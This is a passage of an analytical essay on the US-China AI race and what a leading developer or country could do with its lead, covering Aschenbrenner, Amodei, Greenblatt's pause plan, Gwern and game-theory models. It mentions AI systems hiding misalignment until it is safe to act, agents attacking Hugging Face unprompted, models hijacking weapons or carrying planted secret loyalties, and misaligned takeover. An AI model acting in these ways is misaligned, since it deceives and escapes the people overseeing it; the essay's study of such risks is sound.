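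Aschenbrenner's evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands. He expects billions of automated scientists to do a century of military research in less than a decade. A two-year lead would then equal at least 20 years of ordinary progress, about the size of the gap in 1991. He thinks such a lead could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, because the leader could find the other side's submarines and shoot down its missiles. Robot factories would also make the leader's economy grow by tens of percent a year.

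Aschenbrenner also thinks China can catch up, because it can make adequate chips, builds power stations much faster than the United States does, and can steal the algorithms it lacks, since American laboratories have such poor security. If the Chinese Communist Party got superintelligence first, robot soldiers and police could obey a single leader perfectly. Coups and revolts would no longer threaten him, and his dictatorship, unlike past ones, might never end. Aschenbrenner says he objects to a Chinese lead not simply because American values are better, but because he doesn't know which values are right, and free societies can find and correct their mistakes.

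*Situational Awareness* also argues that a lead would allow time for safety. The United States might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to check that it can control its AI systems. With a two-month lead, it would probably rush ahead out of fear of China, but with a two-year lead, it could use part of that time to pause.

Aschenbrenner considers an early safety treaty fanciful. He argues that Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by secretly building more, whereas a country that cheated on an AI treaty could win outright within months. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear the United States would win. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference in its affairs, and in return it would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

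The Marine Corps University Press article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that the "Free World" must win the race to AGI, and adds that any winner would still face existential risks.

Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to have a lead several times longer than the six or seven months in the estimates quoted earlier, and governments to behave as he expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that looser export controls and commercial deals depart from the security response he predicted. Dubach adds that research on deceptive behavior in AI models weakens the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

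### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed a similar plan, which he called an entente, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. As in Aschenbrenner's plan, democracies would get ahead first and negotiate afterwards. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, expand its AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

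His account of the danger is fullest in an essay of January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. If one country's military controlled it and other countries had nothing similar, he writes, the contest would be like a war between humans and mice. He lists the groups that might misuse such power in order of how much they worry him:

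1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state.
2. Democracies with competitive AI.
3. Other undemocratic countries with large data centers.
4. AI companies, including his own.

Amodei ranks democracies second among the actors that might abuse AI, because a few people can operate AI tools. A government that wants to repress its citizens now depends on soldiers and officials, who may refuse, and AI could remove that obstacle. He would therefore arm democracies with AI in "all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His version of the leadership view thus puts conditions on the chosen group as well as on its rivals. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and wants strict oversight of autonomous weapons.

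In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, democracies have a commanding lead in the quality of their models and in how widely people use them at home and abroad. In the bad one, the Chinese Communist Party is competitive near the frontier, though not necessarily ahead.

Amodei had given a reason for this in January. Even if neither bloc could conquer the other, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with. He hopes that a coalition with much better AI could contain autocracies and limit such abuses. This aim is far more ambitious than self-defense, which might require only rough equality.

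The pacing essays call for slower progress but keep the goal of leading. The third step of the September plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while paying serious attention to whether they comply. Bauschard quotes Amodei on why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. Amodei writes that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid an accident, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

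Only the first of these reasons depends on American companies being more careful than Chinese ones, and the same essay gives some reason to doubt that they are. Amodei describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese developers may well be less careful, but the military argument would still apply if they were just as careful.

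Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei again rejected a halt in the November essay, arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first. He wanted domestic rules to be combined with chip export controls and limits on China's remote use of data centers.

### The argument in Washington

American officials make a simpler argument. In early September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he added, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

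Donald Trump was asked about the subject in Ireland the day after Amodei published his first pacing essay. ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reported that he said "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins."

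Neither man's argument depends on the United States being more careful than China. Trump has called the danger that AI poses to humans "a hoax", according to MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*, and someone who believes that has no reason to want a lead in order to gain time for safety work. This version of the argument is about who ends up with the power. National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a White House roundtable that the country at the forefront of AI would become the leading military power.

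A Chinese official could make the same argument with the countries reversed. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told MyJoyOnline that Beijing also sees a race and thinks China should lead. Aschenbrenner and Amodei do give reasons that an outsider could weigh, such as democracies' ability to correct mistakes.

Bessent doesn't ignore safety altogether. In May he said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of negotiating from strength. Trump's policy has also been less consistent than his slogan. According to an article on the website of the Office of Senator Banks (2026), Trump postponed an executive order on AI because it might get in the way of the American lead,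 then less than two weeks later signed a similar one that asked companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release.

If a Chinese lead really meant that nothing else mattered, it would be as bad as human extinction. A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let a be the chance that people lose control of AI, whoever leads, and let p be the chance that the United States leads. Count an American lead without loss of control as worth 1, a Chinese lead without loss of control as worth v, and loss of control as worth 0. The expected value is then

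(1 − a) × [p + (1 − p) × v].

Suppose a is 10 percent, and racing would raise p from 60 to 80 percent. If v is 0.5, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of losing control. If v is 0, racing is worthwhile even if it adds 22 points. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore reach opposite conclusions about racing if they disagree about how bad a Chinese lead would be.

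Bessent makes a separate claim, that the United States can't pause unless China does. ChinaTalk's estimates of how much Chinese developers depend on American models strengthen the case that the United States could regulate on its own.

### A lead in what?

Bauschard, a debate coach who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities make a leader, and for a country the answer isn't obvious. One country might have the best models while another has more robots, or uses AI in more of its factories and hospitals. Building drones also takes minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains, however good the model that flies them.

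He would ask whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will outlast the next model release. China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American infrastructure with AI and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. A higher place on a leaderboard would not be enough by itself. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told MyJoyOnline that the United States could lead at the frontier while China gained enormous influence by making capable AI cheap and widely available.

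Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence overcomes such limits, since it can design the robots that build the factories. But the lead would then have to last until the factories were running. He says a lead of only months might be decisive if progress were fast enough, for example because the leader could hack its rival's forces and shut them down. That is possible, but it is a much more specific prediction than "whoever wins AI wins".

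In the article on Senator Banks's website, Congressman Brian Mast argues that a lead of six days matters because the United States could use a new model to find and repair security holes before China could exploit them. Six days may be enough for some repairs, but it could be useless for Aschenbrenner's plan, which calls for two years.

The length of the contest is also in dispute. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges the assumptions in Anthropic's 2028 paper that transformative AI will arrive within two years and that only actions taken in that time will decide the outcome. It notes that Amodei had already published a version of the two scenarios in January 2025. If the contest goes on for decades, a lead in 2028 matters less, and there is less reason to take risks to get it.

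### Could the winner control what it won?

Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. His main reason is that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the competition a suicide race because he expects both sides to lose if either builds AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He wants each government to impose safety standards on its own companies and let them build AI tools that people can control. Each would have a selfish reason to do so, since neither wants to lose power to a machine.

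In terms of the calculation above, Tegmark is saying that a is high. If a is 90 percent instead of 10 and v is still 0.5, racing stops being worthwhile once it adds about one percentage point to the danger.

Amodei replies that a is not that high. In January he wrote that he did not consider misalignment inevitable, or even probable from first principles. The dispute over the entente is therefore largely about how hard alignment is. Tegmark's criticism has less force against Trump, who doesn't accept that the danger exists, though it would still apply if Trump were wrong.

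Bauschard thinks that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then treating China's AI as an obedient weapon. The passage he quotes is more careful, since it covers both possibilities. But a system can't escape control and obey the Party at the same time. The more likely Amodei thinks a Chinese system is to escape control, the less likely he should think the Party is to use it to dominate the world.

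### Why a rival might not wait

A large American lead could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Aschenbrenner accepts much of this, and writes that the incentives to strike first will be "tremendous" because each side will want to disable its rival's computing clusters before they make the rival unbeatable.

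The usual reply is that falling behind would be worse, because nobody could undo a rival's lead. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement may let the leader keep pulling further ahead. If that leader were China, democracies could not catch up once they discovered what it meant to do.

Critics question whether China intends to do this. An article quoted in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. It notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he doesn't want to depend on that. His caution is reasonable, but China has the same reason to be cautious about the United States. If a lead can't be undone, each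 side has more reason to attack before the other gets one.

Aschenbrenner hopes that his deal would remove the motive for an attack. The timing would be difficult, because the United States would have to be far enough ahead to convince China that it had lost, while China could still do a great deal of damage. China would also have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that would soon be able to break it with few consequences. Amodei made such a promise harder to believe when he wrote in January that democracies should be able to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

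The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes that a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition should have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. China would have more reason to trust a promise that such a body could enforce. But the democracies would have to let it restrict their own systems too, and so give up some of the power they wanted from a lead.

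## What is the leading group supposed to do with its lead?

Aschenbrenner would use an American lead to bargain with China. People who want a careful company or country to be ahead have suggested four other uses. The leader could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, slow down for safety work just before the most dangerous stage, have its best models do safety work that everybody can use, or use its standing to shape laws and industry practice. Some of these might require a lead of years, and others may not require a lead at all.

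### A single act that stops everyone else

The most ambitious use of a lead requires a decisive strategic advantage over all rivals. A developer with that much power could act once to stop others from building dangerous AI, without having to rule anyone. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act. In 2017, MIRI hoped that a careful project would carry one out.

The developer would first have to build a system far more capable than its rivals', and align it well enough to carry out one dangerous task exactly as intended. It would also have to keep rivals from stealing or attacking the system. Then it would use the system to disable their projects, perhaps by breaking into the computers that run them. Since rivals can buy new computers and start again, the developer would have to keep stopping them until somebody found a way to build advanced AI safely.

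The lead needed for this depends on how fast technology is moving. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that 0.3 to 3 years could be enough if AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times faster than before. Three years at 10 times the usual speed, or 0.3 years at 100 times, equals 30 years of ordinary progress, about the gap that Aschenbrenner sees between the two sides in the Gulf War.

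Kokotajlo was answering people who expected AI to develop more like the Industrial Revolution. As he paraphrases their view in the AI Impacts version of the post, many projects would trade and steal one another's ideas, and the runners-up would be only slightly weaker than the leader and would form coalitions against it. He replied that a leader could hoard its innovations, though this would not work if AI also made secrets leak ten times as fast. His figures are a rough guide at best, because a few months later he decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw and published a corrected version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

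Even a long lead in AI might not make a small group powerful enough. Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, considers an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too demanding, because a team that controlled enough of the world's armies would not need most of the world's economy. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets than the company was to seize theirs. But he agreed that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world.

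The participants disagreed about the atomic bomb too. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while it alone had the bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its industry, to Germany, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. A weapon that only one side has may not be decisive if the other side can absorb the damage and rebuild.

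A lead can also fade or grow without any single act causing it. RAND researchers modeled two competing economies to find out when economic feedback makes a temporary technological lead last. In one possible feedback loop, the leader earns more from its AI and spends the money on more computing power. They warn that a government that misjudges the situation can overreact to a lead that will soon disappear or underestimate one that will last.

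The biggest difficulty with a pivotal act may be that it requires a very powerful and trustworthy AI before anyone has had the extra time the act is supposed to provide. Charbel Raphael reviewed a research plan by Davidad, a program director, and thought it was the only plan that could produce an AI capable of a true pivotal act. He liked the plan partly because people might carry it out somewhat democratically, but he expected it to come too late.

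Rivals may also strike first, as Aschenbrenner warns. *Please don't win the AI race* describes a scenario with the usual roles reversed, in which American politicians realize that they might win a war now but would lose one against a Chinese superintelligence. A developer preparing a pivotal act would give its rivals the same reason to attack early. A group able to stop everyone else could also easily abuse that power.

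### Slowing down at the last moment

A leader could instead give up some or all of its lead by slowing down to do safety work. This plan is less aggressive because the leader needs to control only its own projects.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, and a co-author have drafted instructions for a company in this position. According to a summary, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they assume a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and its leaders are willing to slow down for several months. The company would then take these steps.

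1. It prepares until AI makes the labor that goes into AI research roughly three times as fast.
2. It keeps making its models more capable, but now takes precautions against models that secretly work against it. It also puts the models to work on safety.
3. It pauses when its models have enough general ability to take over AI research and safety work, whether or not it can trust them yet.
4. It uses the pause to make them trustworthy, and then hands them the job of developing their successors and making strategic decisions.

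The pause comes late because more capable models can help more with the safety work. If models triple the speed of safety research, for example, a four-month pause produces as much as a year of unassisted work. This plan depends on the company being able to keep its models under control until then. If it can't, it may have to pause sooner, although Greenblatt and his co-author would accept some risk of losing control early on to save time for the later stage. A company with an unusually long lead could pause twice.

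Suppose that the leader is six months ahead and pauses for four. What remains of its lead depends on how fast its rivals move in the meantime. If they progress at s times their ordinary speed during the pause, the remaining lead in months is

6 − 4s.

The table gives four cases with invented speeds. In the last one, the rival has enough computing power to run the stolen model and improve it.

| What the rival does during the pause | Position when the leader resumes |
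|---|---|
| Continues at its ordinary speed | Leader is 2 months ahead |
| Copies the leader's methods and moves at 1.5 times its ordinary speed | Level |
| Has no new models to copy and moves at half its ordinary speed | Leader is 4 months ahead |
| Steals the leader's best model after one month, then continues at its ordinary speed | Rival is 3 months ahead |

A leader that discovered the theft could resume at once. It would then be level with the thief, but would have done one month of safety work instead of four. But if the thief took only the leader's safety methods, the leader would probably be pleased, because the thief's system would be safer and no more capable.

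The plan saves part of the lead for after the pause, because safe methods may be slower or more expensive than unsafe ones. Alignment researchers call this disadvantage the alignment tax. If the company ends its pause two months ahead and safety measures then slow it to 80 percent of its rival's speed, the rival catches up in ten months. If they slow it to half the rival's speed, the rival catches up in four months.

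Theft of models and algorithms is disastrous for a company that wants to stop at the last moment while still ahead, but it also makes the lead a weaker reason not to slow down sooner. Greenblatt and his co-author discuss a case in which American companies coordinate well but cannot keep their secrets, so most Chinese progress comes from leaked American models and algorithms. The Americans would then lose very little by slowing down early, because going faster would mainly give Chinese developers better models to steal. The American companies could match the speed China would reach by itself, which would leave the most time overall for safety work.

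Four months may be far too short. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, argues that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with expert AI help. A misaligned model that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot rely on testing to find every failure and fix it. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat some of the training. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that human researchers alone might not finish it in ten years.

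Greenblatt and his co-author are not optimistic either. They write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, because a lead of a few months is too short to achieve a high degree of safety. They still recommend the plan as the best use of limited resources, but they expect companies to do something much less reasonable.

### How much time each plan provides

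The roadmap is a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario Greenblatt helped write. It sorts strategies into plans labeled A to D, mainly by who is willing to slow down. The table shows how much time each plan would provide, according to the scenario and Kokotajlo's account of it.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| D: race to superintelligence | Nobody who can slow the leading companies | None set aside |
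| C: burn the lead | The leading company, or the US government acting alone | A few months at most |
| B: fight China | The US government, which also tries to sabotage Chinese AI | The existing lead, plus whatever sabotage adds |
| A: make a deal | The US and Chinese governments | About ten years, with superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes Plan D as mostly the path the world is still on. The company in the worked example is following Plan C. It has to fit all its safety work into whatever lead it has, so under Plan C the size of the lead limits how safe the result can be.

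Plan B extends the lead by holding others back. Greenblatt and his co-author suggest that a leader's models could help by designing weapons to attack data centers. They admit this would be dangerous, especially if the models hijacked the weapons. This plan combines the second use of a lead with a milder form of the first, and it gives the rival a strong reason to retaliate.

Moving from Plan B to Plan A, in which the two governments agree, adds the most time. Kokotajlo wants that agreement to let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier, partly so that no small group controls all the most powerful AI. Plan A, which allows by far the most time, would deliberately give up the lead that Plans B and C depend on. The United States might still need a lead at first, if China is readier to make a deal with a country that is ahead, but it would not have to keep one.

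### "Then what?"

The essayist Gwern thinks people who want to win the AI race have not thought far enough ahead. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he supposes the United States builds AGI a year or two before China. China's leaders realize they have made a terrible mistake, declare a national emergency and start racing. They now know AGI is possible, and they can borrow, steal or imitate much of the American work. For about a year, only the United States has millions of AGIs, and Gwern asks what it will do with them.

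Gwern lists some possible answers. The winner could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, or persuade the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. The winner could also share or license the technology to buy China off, or do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 percent before China's AGIs arrive. Gwern challenges advocates of racing to say which of these they have in mind and why they expect it to happen. Even if they have a plan, they may not be the ones who decide, and governments tend to prefer easier, temporary solutions.

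Gwern's historical example is the Manhattan Project. Its leaders had wanted to beat Hitler to the bomb, and Gwern thinks that once it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, they should have asked what came next. By getting the bomb, the United States made other countries want one, above all the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann favored a nuclear attack on Moscow, which Gwern thinks could, at least in theory, have kept the American monopoly. But the United States was never going to carry out such an attack, so the monopoly was only temporary.

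This objection applies to the inequality in the first section, where q is the probability that the chosen group uses its lead as promised. If the group has not said what it will do, nobody can estimate q or how much good the lead would do. A plan the group would never carry out is hardly better, because it makes q close to zero.

Gwern's complaint is less fair to some advocates than to others. Aschenbrenner did propose a use for the lead, which was to offer China a deal. Greenblatt and his co-author describe four ways the leading project might prevent a disaster after it hands control to its AI systems.

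- It solves alignment and gives the solution to its competitors. If the solution is cheap enough, they use it, and the world ends up with many aligned AI systems.
- It stays ahead of every competitor, first in software and then in physical technology.
- It gets governments to stop its competitors, or to require all of them to use the solution even though it is expensive.
- It sabotages its competitors by hacking them or by planting secret loyalties in their models. In an extreme case, it takes over the world.

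Sabotage is one of the options Gwern had already listed, and it raises the same doubts about whether anyone would go through with it. Staying ahead is not on his list, but it might work if the leader's AI systems improve themselves so fast that nobody can catch up. However, a leader slowed by a high alignment tax could lose that race to a less careful rival.

Greenblatt and his co-author also write that after the handoff the people inside the company will no longer need an overall strategy, because the AI systems will choose one. Gwern had anticipated this answer too, and calls it unserious to say you will ask the AGIs for an idea. An AGI cannot help much if its owners refuse every plan that would work. It might find something that people have missed, but a company that counts on this is betting that there is a good option nobody can currently describe.

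A more modest reply is that a leader might need to stay ahead only long enough to get through the first dangerous stage safely and pass on what it has learned before others reach that stage. Gwern's question about the following year still applies, but the answer could be that rivals build safer systems that year than they otherwise would have.

Someone who accepts this reply might not even want to stay ahead. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a plan for an imaginary developer called Magma, includes letting others overtake Magma as one possible outcome. Greenblatt and his co-author call this "self-immolation". The company stops making its models more capable, moves all its resources to safety, and tries to give the results to whoever gets ahead. Giving up its position also shows governments and competitors that its fears are sincere.

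They doubt that this will happen, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. A company will also be tempted to say that its competitors would not use its safety methods properly, an argument they warn may be self-serving. Still, they find it quite plausible that people will look back on self-immolation as the obviously right choice. A group that wanted a lead only for safety would have to take the option seriously.

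### Safety work that everyone can use

The first of Greenblatt's four endings is close to an older proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *How AI could take over the world*, he discussed the value of a successful and careful AI lab. His example was a company months ahead of its competitors. It would put its money, best people and most advanced AI systems into safety research, and publish any protective measures it found so that everyone could use them.

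The company would need models good enough to speed up the research, enough computing power to run many copies of them, and a way to check their results. Its lead, if it had one, would have to be long enough for it to finish the work and for others to adopt it before they built something dangerous. The research alone might take months, and a competitor that had already begun a large training run might not want to restart it.

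The plan also depends heavily on the size of the alignment tax. If a new method costs little, or makes models more useful to customers, competitors will probably adopt it. If it makes models much slower or more expensive, the competitors in the greatest hurry, who most need it, will ignore it. The leader would then need government help or have to return to one of the more forceful plans.

Some useful work does not require competitors to change their models. A company's AI systems could find security holes in widely used software or design ways for countries to check that others are keeping an agreement. In the interview about *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo said that defenders with better AI and more money can probably deal with most criminals and terrorists. He was less sure about biological weapons, because one terrorist might need to make only one very good pathogen, while the defenders have to protect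 everyone.

A careful company may also keep delaying the switch from building better models to making them safe. Karnofsky acknowledged that until AI becomes an existential danger, a company can always argue that it must move fast and raise money now so that it can do good later. Because this argument has no stopping point, the instructions for using a lead specify a level of capability at which to pause, although that level will be hard to measure and the company does the measuring itself.

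### Influence over laws and rivals

A leader can also try to change the rules that everyone follows. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* makes this case for countries, arguing that democracies that lead in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it. A company could first adopt a practice itself, such as letting outsiders test its models before release. If its business doesn't suffer, it can tell lawmakers so, and competitors will find it harder to argue that the practice is too expensive. Lawmakers can then make it compulsory. The race to the top relies on competitors following the same kind of example without a law that requires it.

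A six-month lead is of limited use here, because passing a law and putting it into effect often takes longer. The company needs to be important for years, through several generations of models, though it doesn't have to be in front the whole time. It also needs lawmakers to believe that it wants the rule for safety. A leader that calls for strict rules may be trying to shut out its competitors, and one of Greenblatt's endings would do so openly, with governments barring everyone except the leader from building advanced AI. Lawmakers have better reason to believe the leader if the rules would slow it too, but its investors then have more reason to object.

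A country's lead can help more directly. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because he, like ChinaTalk, expects a slower United States to slow China too. This works only if others follow the American companies. But the United States doesn't need a lead large enough to dominate China, and it doesn't need to try to increase the lead it has.

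### Does a careful company have to be first?

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says there are ways to reduce AI risk "that you can only do if you're a competitive frontier AI company", which a careful company can be without being in first place.

Being first gives a company more time with the most capable models. Suppose a company needs models with a certain level of ability to do good safety research. The leader has them in January, the company in second place has them in March, and AI becomes very dangerous in December. The leader gets eleven months of research and the other company gets nine, so most of the benefit does not depend on being first. If AI becomes very dangerous in April instead, the leader gets three months and the other company gets only one. Being first therefore matters much more if dangerous AI arrives soon after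 models that are useful for safety research.

Even then, the careful company's results are useful only if the others adopt them. If the methods add little expense or delay, the leader can adopt them from a careful company in second place that publishes its work. If they add a lot, a careful company in first place will have as much trouble as one in second persuading reckless competitors to use them, though at least its own systems will be safer.

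The case for being first is even weaker if the aim is to influence laws. Lawmakers may pay most attention to the company with the best model, but they also listen to its competitors. A company in second place can show just as well as the leader that a safety practice is affordable. Its example may even be more convincing, because nobody can say that only the leader can afford the practice. Any resulting law would also apply to the leader.

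## When does racing make disaster less likely?

A careful company may gain something by being first, but trying to be first gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Whether racing lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on how the rivals respond and how dangerous the technology is. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, lets people state assumptions about both and work out what follows.

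### Three games with invented payoffs

Grace uses three simple games to argue that the contest to build AI may not be an arms race. In each game, two players each own ten units of wealth and choose whether to build or pass.

In the arms race, a player who builds weapons loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other player's ten units. If both build, each loses one unit and takes nothing. In the suicide race, both players lose everything if either player builds, and a builder still loses the one unit for building. In the safety-or-suicide race, there is a 50 percent chance that building destroys everything. Otherwise, the rules of the arms race apply.

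The table gives your payoff first and your rival's second.

| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only you build | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| Only your rival builds | −10, 9 | −10, −11 | −10, −1 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

In the arms race, you do better by building whether or not your rival does. You get 9 instead of 0 if it doesn't build, and −1 instead of −10 if it does. Your rival reasons the same way, so you both build and both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

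In the suicide race, building lowers your payoff by an extra unit and cannot save you, so you have no reason to build even if your rival is about to. In the safety-or-suicide race, your best move is to do whatever your rival does. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together, but will each settle for a rabbit if they can't rely on the other.

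The three games are special cases of one. Let p be the chance that any building destroys everything. Building alone then pays 9(1 − p) − 11p, or 9 − 20p. If both players build, each gets −1 − 10p. Passing while the other builds pays −10 whatever p is. The best choice therefore depends on p:

- If p is below 0.45, build whatever the other player does.
- If p is between 0.45 and 0.9, do what the other player does.
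- If p is above 0.9, never build.

These thresholds follow from invented payoffs and are not real-world estimates. Grace notes that human extinction is not ten times as bad as the research costs of building AI. But the games show that a rival's determination to build AI is not always a reason to build it too.

In the middle range, a good deal depends on trust. Suppose you think your rival will build with probability x. On average, building pays you more than passing when

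x > (20p − 9) / 10p.

If p is 0.5, a player should build once it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that its rival will. The threshold rises to 50 percent if p is 0.6, and to about 88 percent if p is 0.8. Two players who would both prefer a pause can therefore end up racing because of a fairly slight suspicion, unless they think the technology is very dangerous.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

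*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Because safety work slows capability down, each country cuts safety work to the minimum. The paper leaves disaster out of the definition on the grounds that the risk of domination by a rival is immediate, while the risk from misalignment lies in the future. The result therefore applies to governments that care only about relative power, and a government worried about disaster might act differently.

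Once disaster counts as a loss for everyone, a stable pause becomes possible. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, makes the point with a model simpler than Grace's, in which building costs nothing. Let W be the value of winning with a safe system, D the harm from a disaster, and p again the chance of one. If the rival pauses, building is worthwhile only when (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means that

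p < W / (W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of disaster. Above it, a player who trusts the rival to pause does best by pausing too. The post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety, who claims that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent. In this model, that would be true only if the value of winning exceeded the harm of disaster.

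The formula has no term for how bad it would be to lose the race. Fear of losing makes a player less willing to risk being the only one that pauses, but it gives no reason to break a pause that both sides are keeping. If Bessent is right that nothing else matters once China pulls ahead, the United States has a strong reason to demand proof that China has stopped, but that doesn't mean it should keep building after getting that proof.

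Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about countries and call the contest a trust dilemma. They begin with two assumptions that might motivate a race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments put survival first. They argue that if both are true, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of AI and damage to liberal democracy.

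Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that choose between developing AGI at a baseline speed and going faster by neglecting precautions. Cooperation becomes more stable when both countries think the costs of AGI exceed the advantage of getting it first. The model starts from the leadership view's first premise, since exactly one country will build AGI whatever the two decide, but a joint decision to go more slowly can still be stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

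### What if the rival's mistake destroys you too?

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city has little reason to pull in a horse just because other cities are doing so.

One reader replying to *AI as a Trojan horse race* on the forum LessWrong objected that a real Trojan horse destroys only the city that lets it in, whereas a rival's misaligned AI would destroy you too. Another suggested imagining that the competitors all live in one city and are pulling horses into different districts.

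Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this objection into a formal argument for why a race may continue even when everyone knows that it is dangerous. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the harm each side suffers if it is not safe. If the winner takes everything, the two sides expect

- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
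- follower: −(1 − π)D

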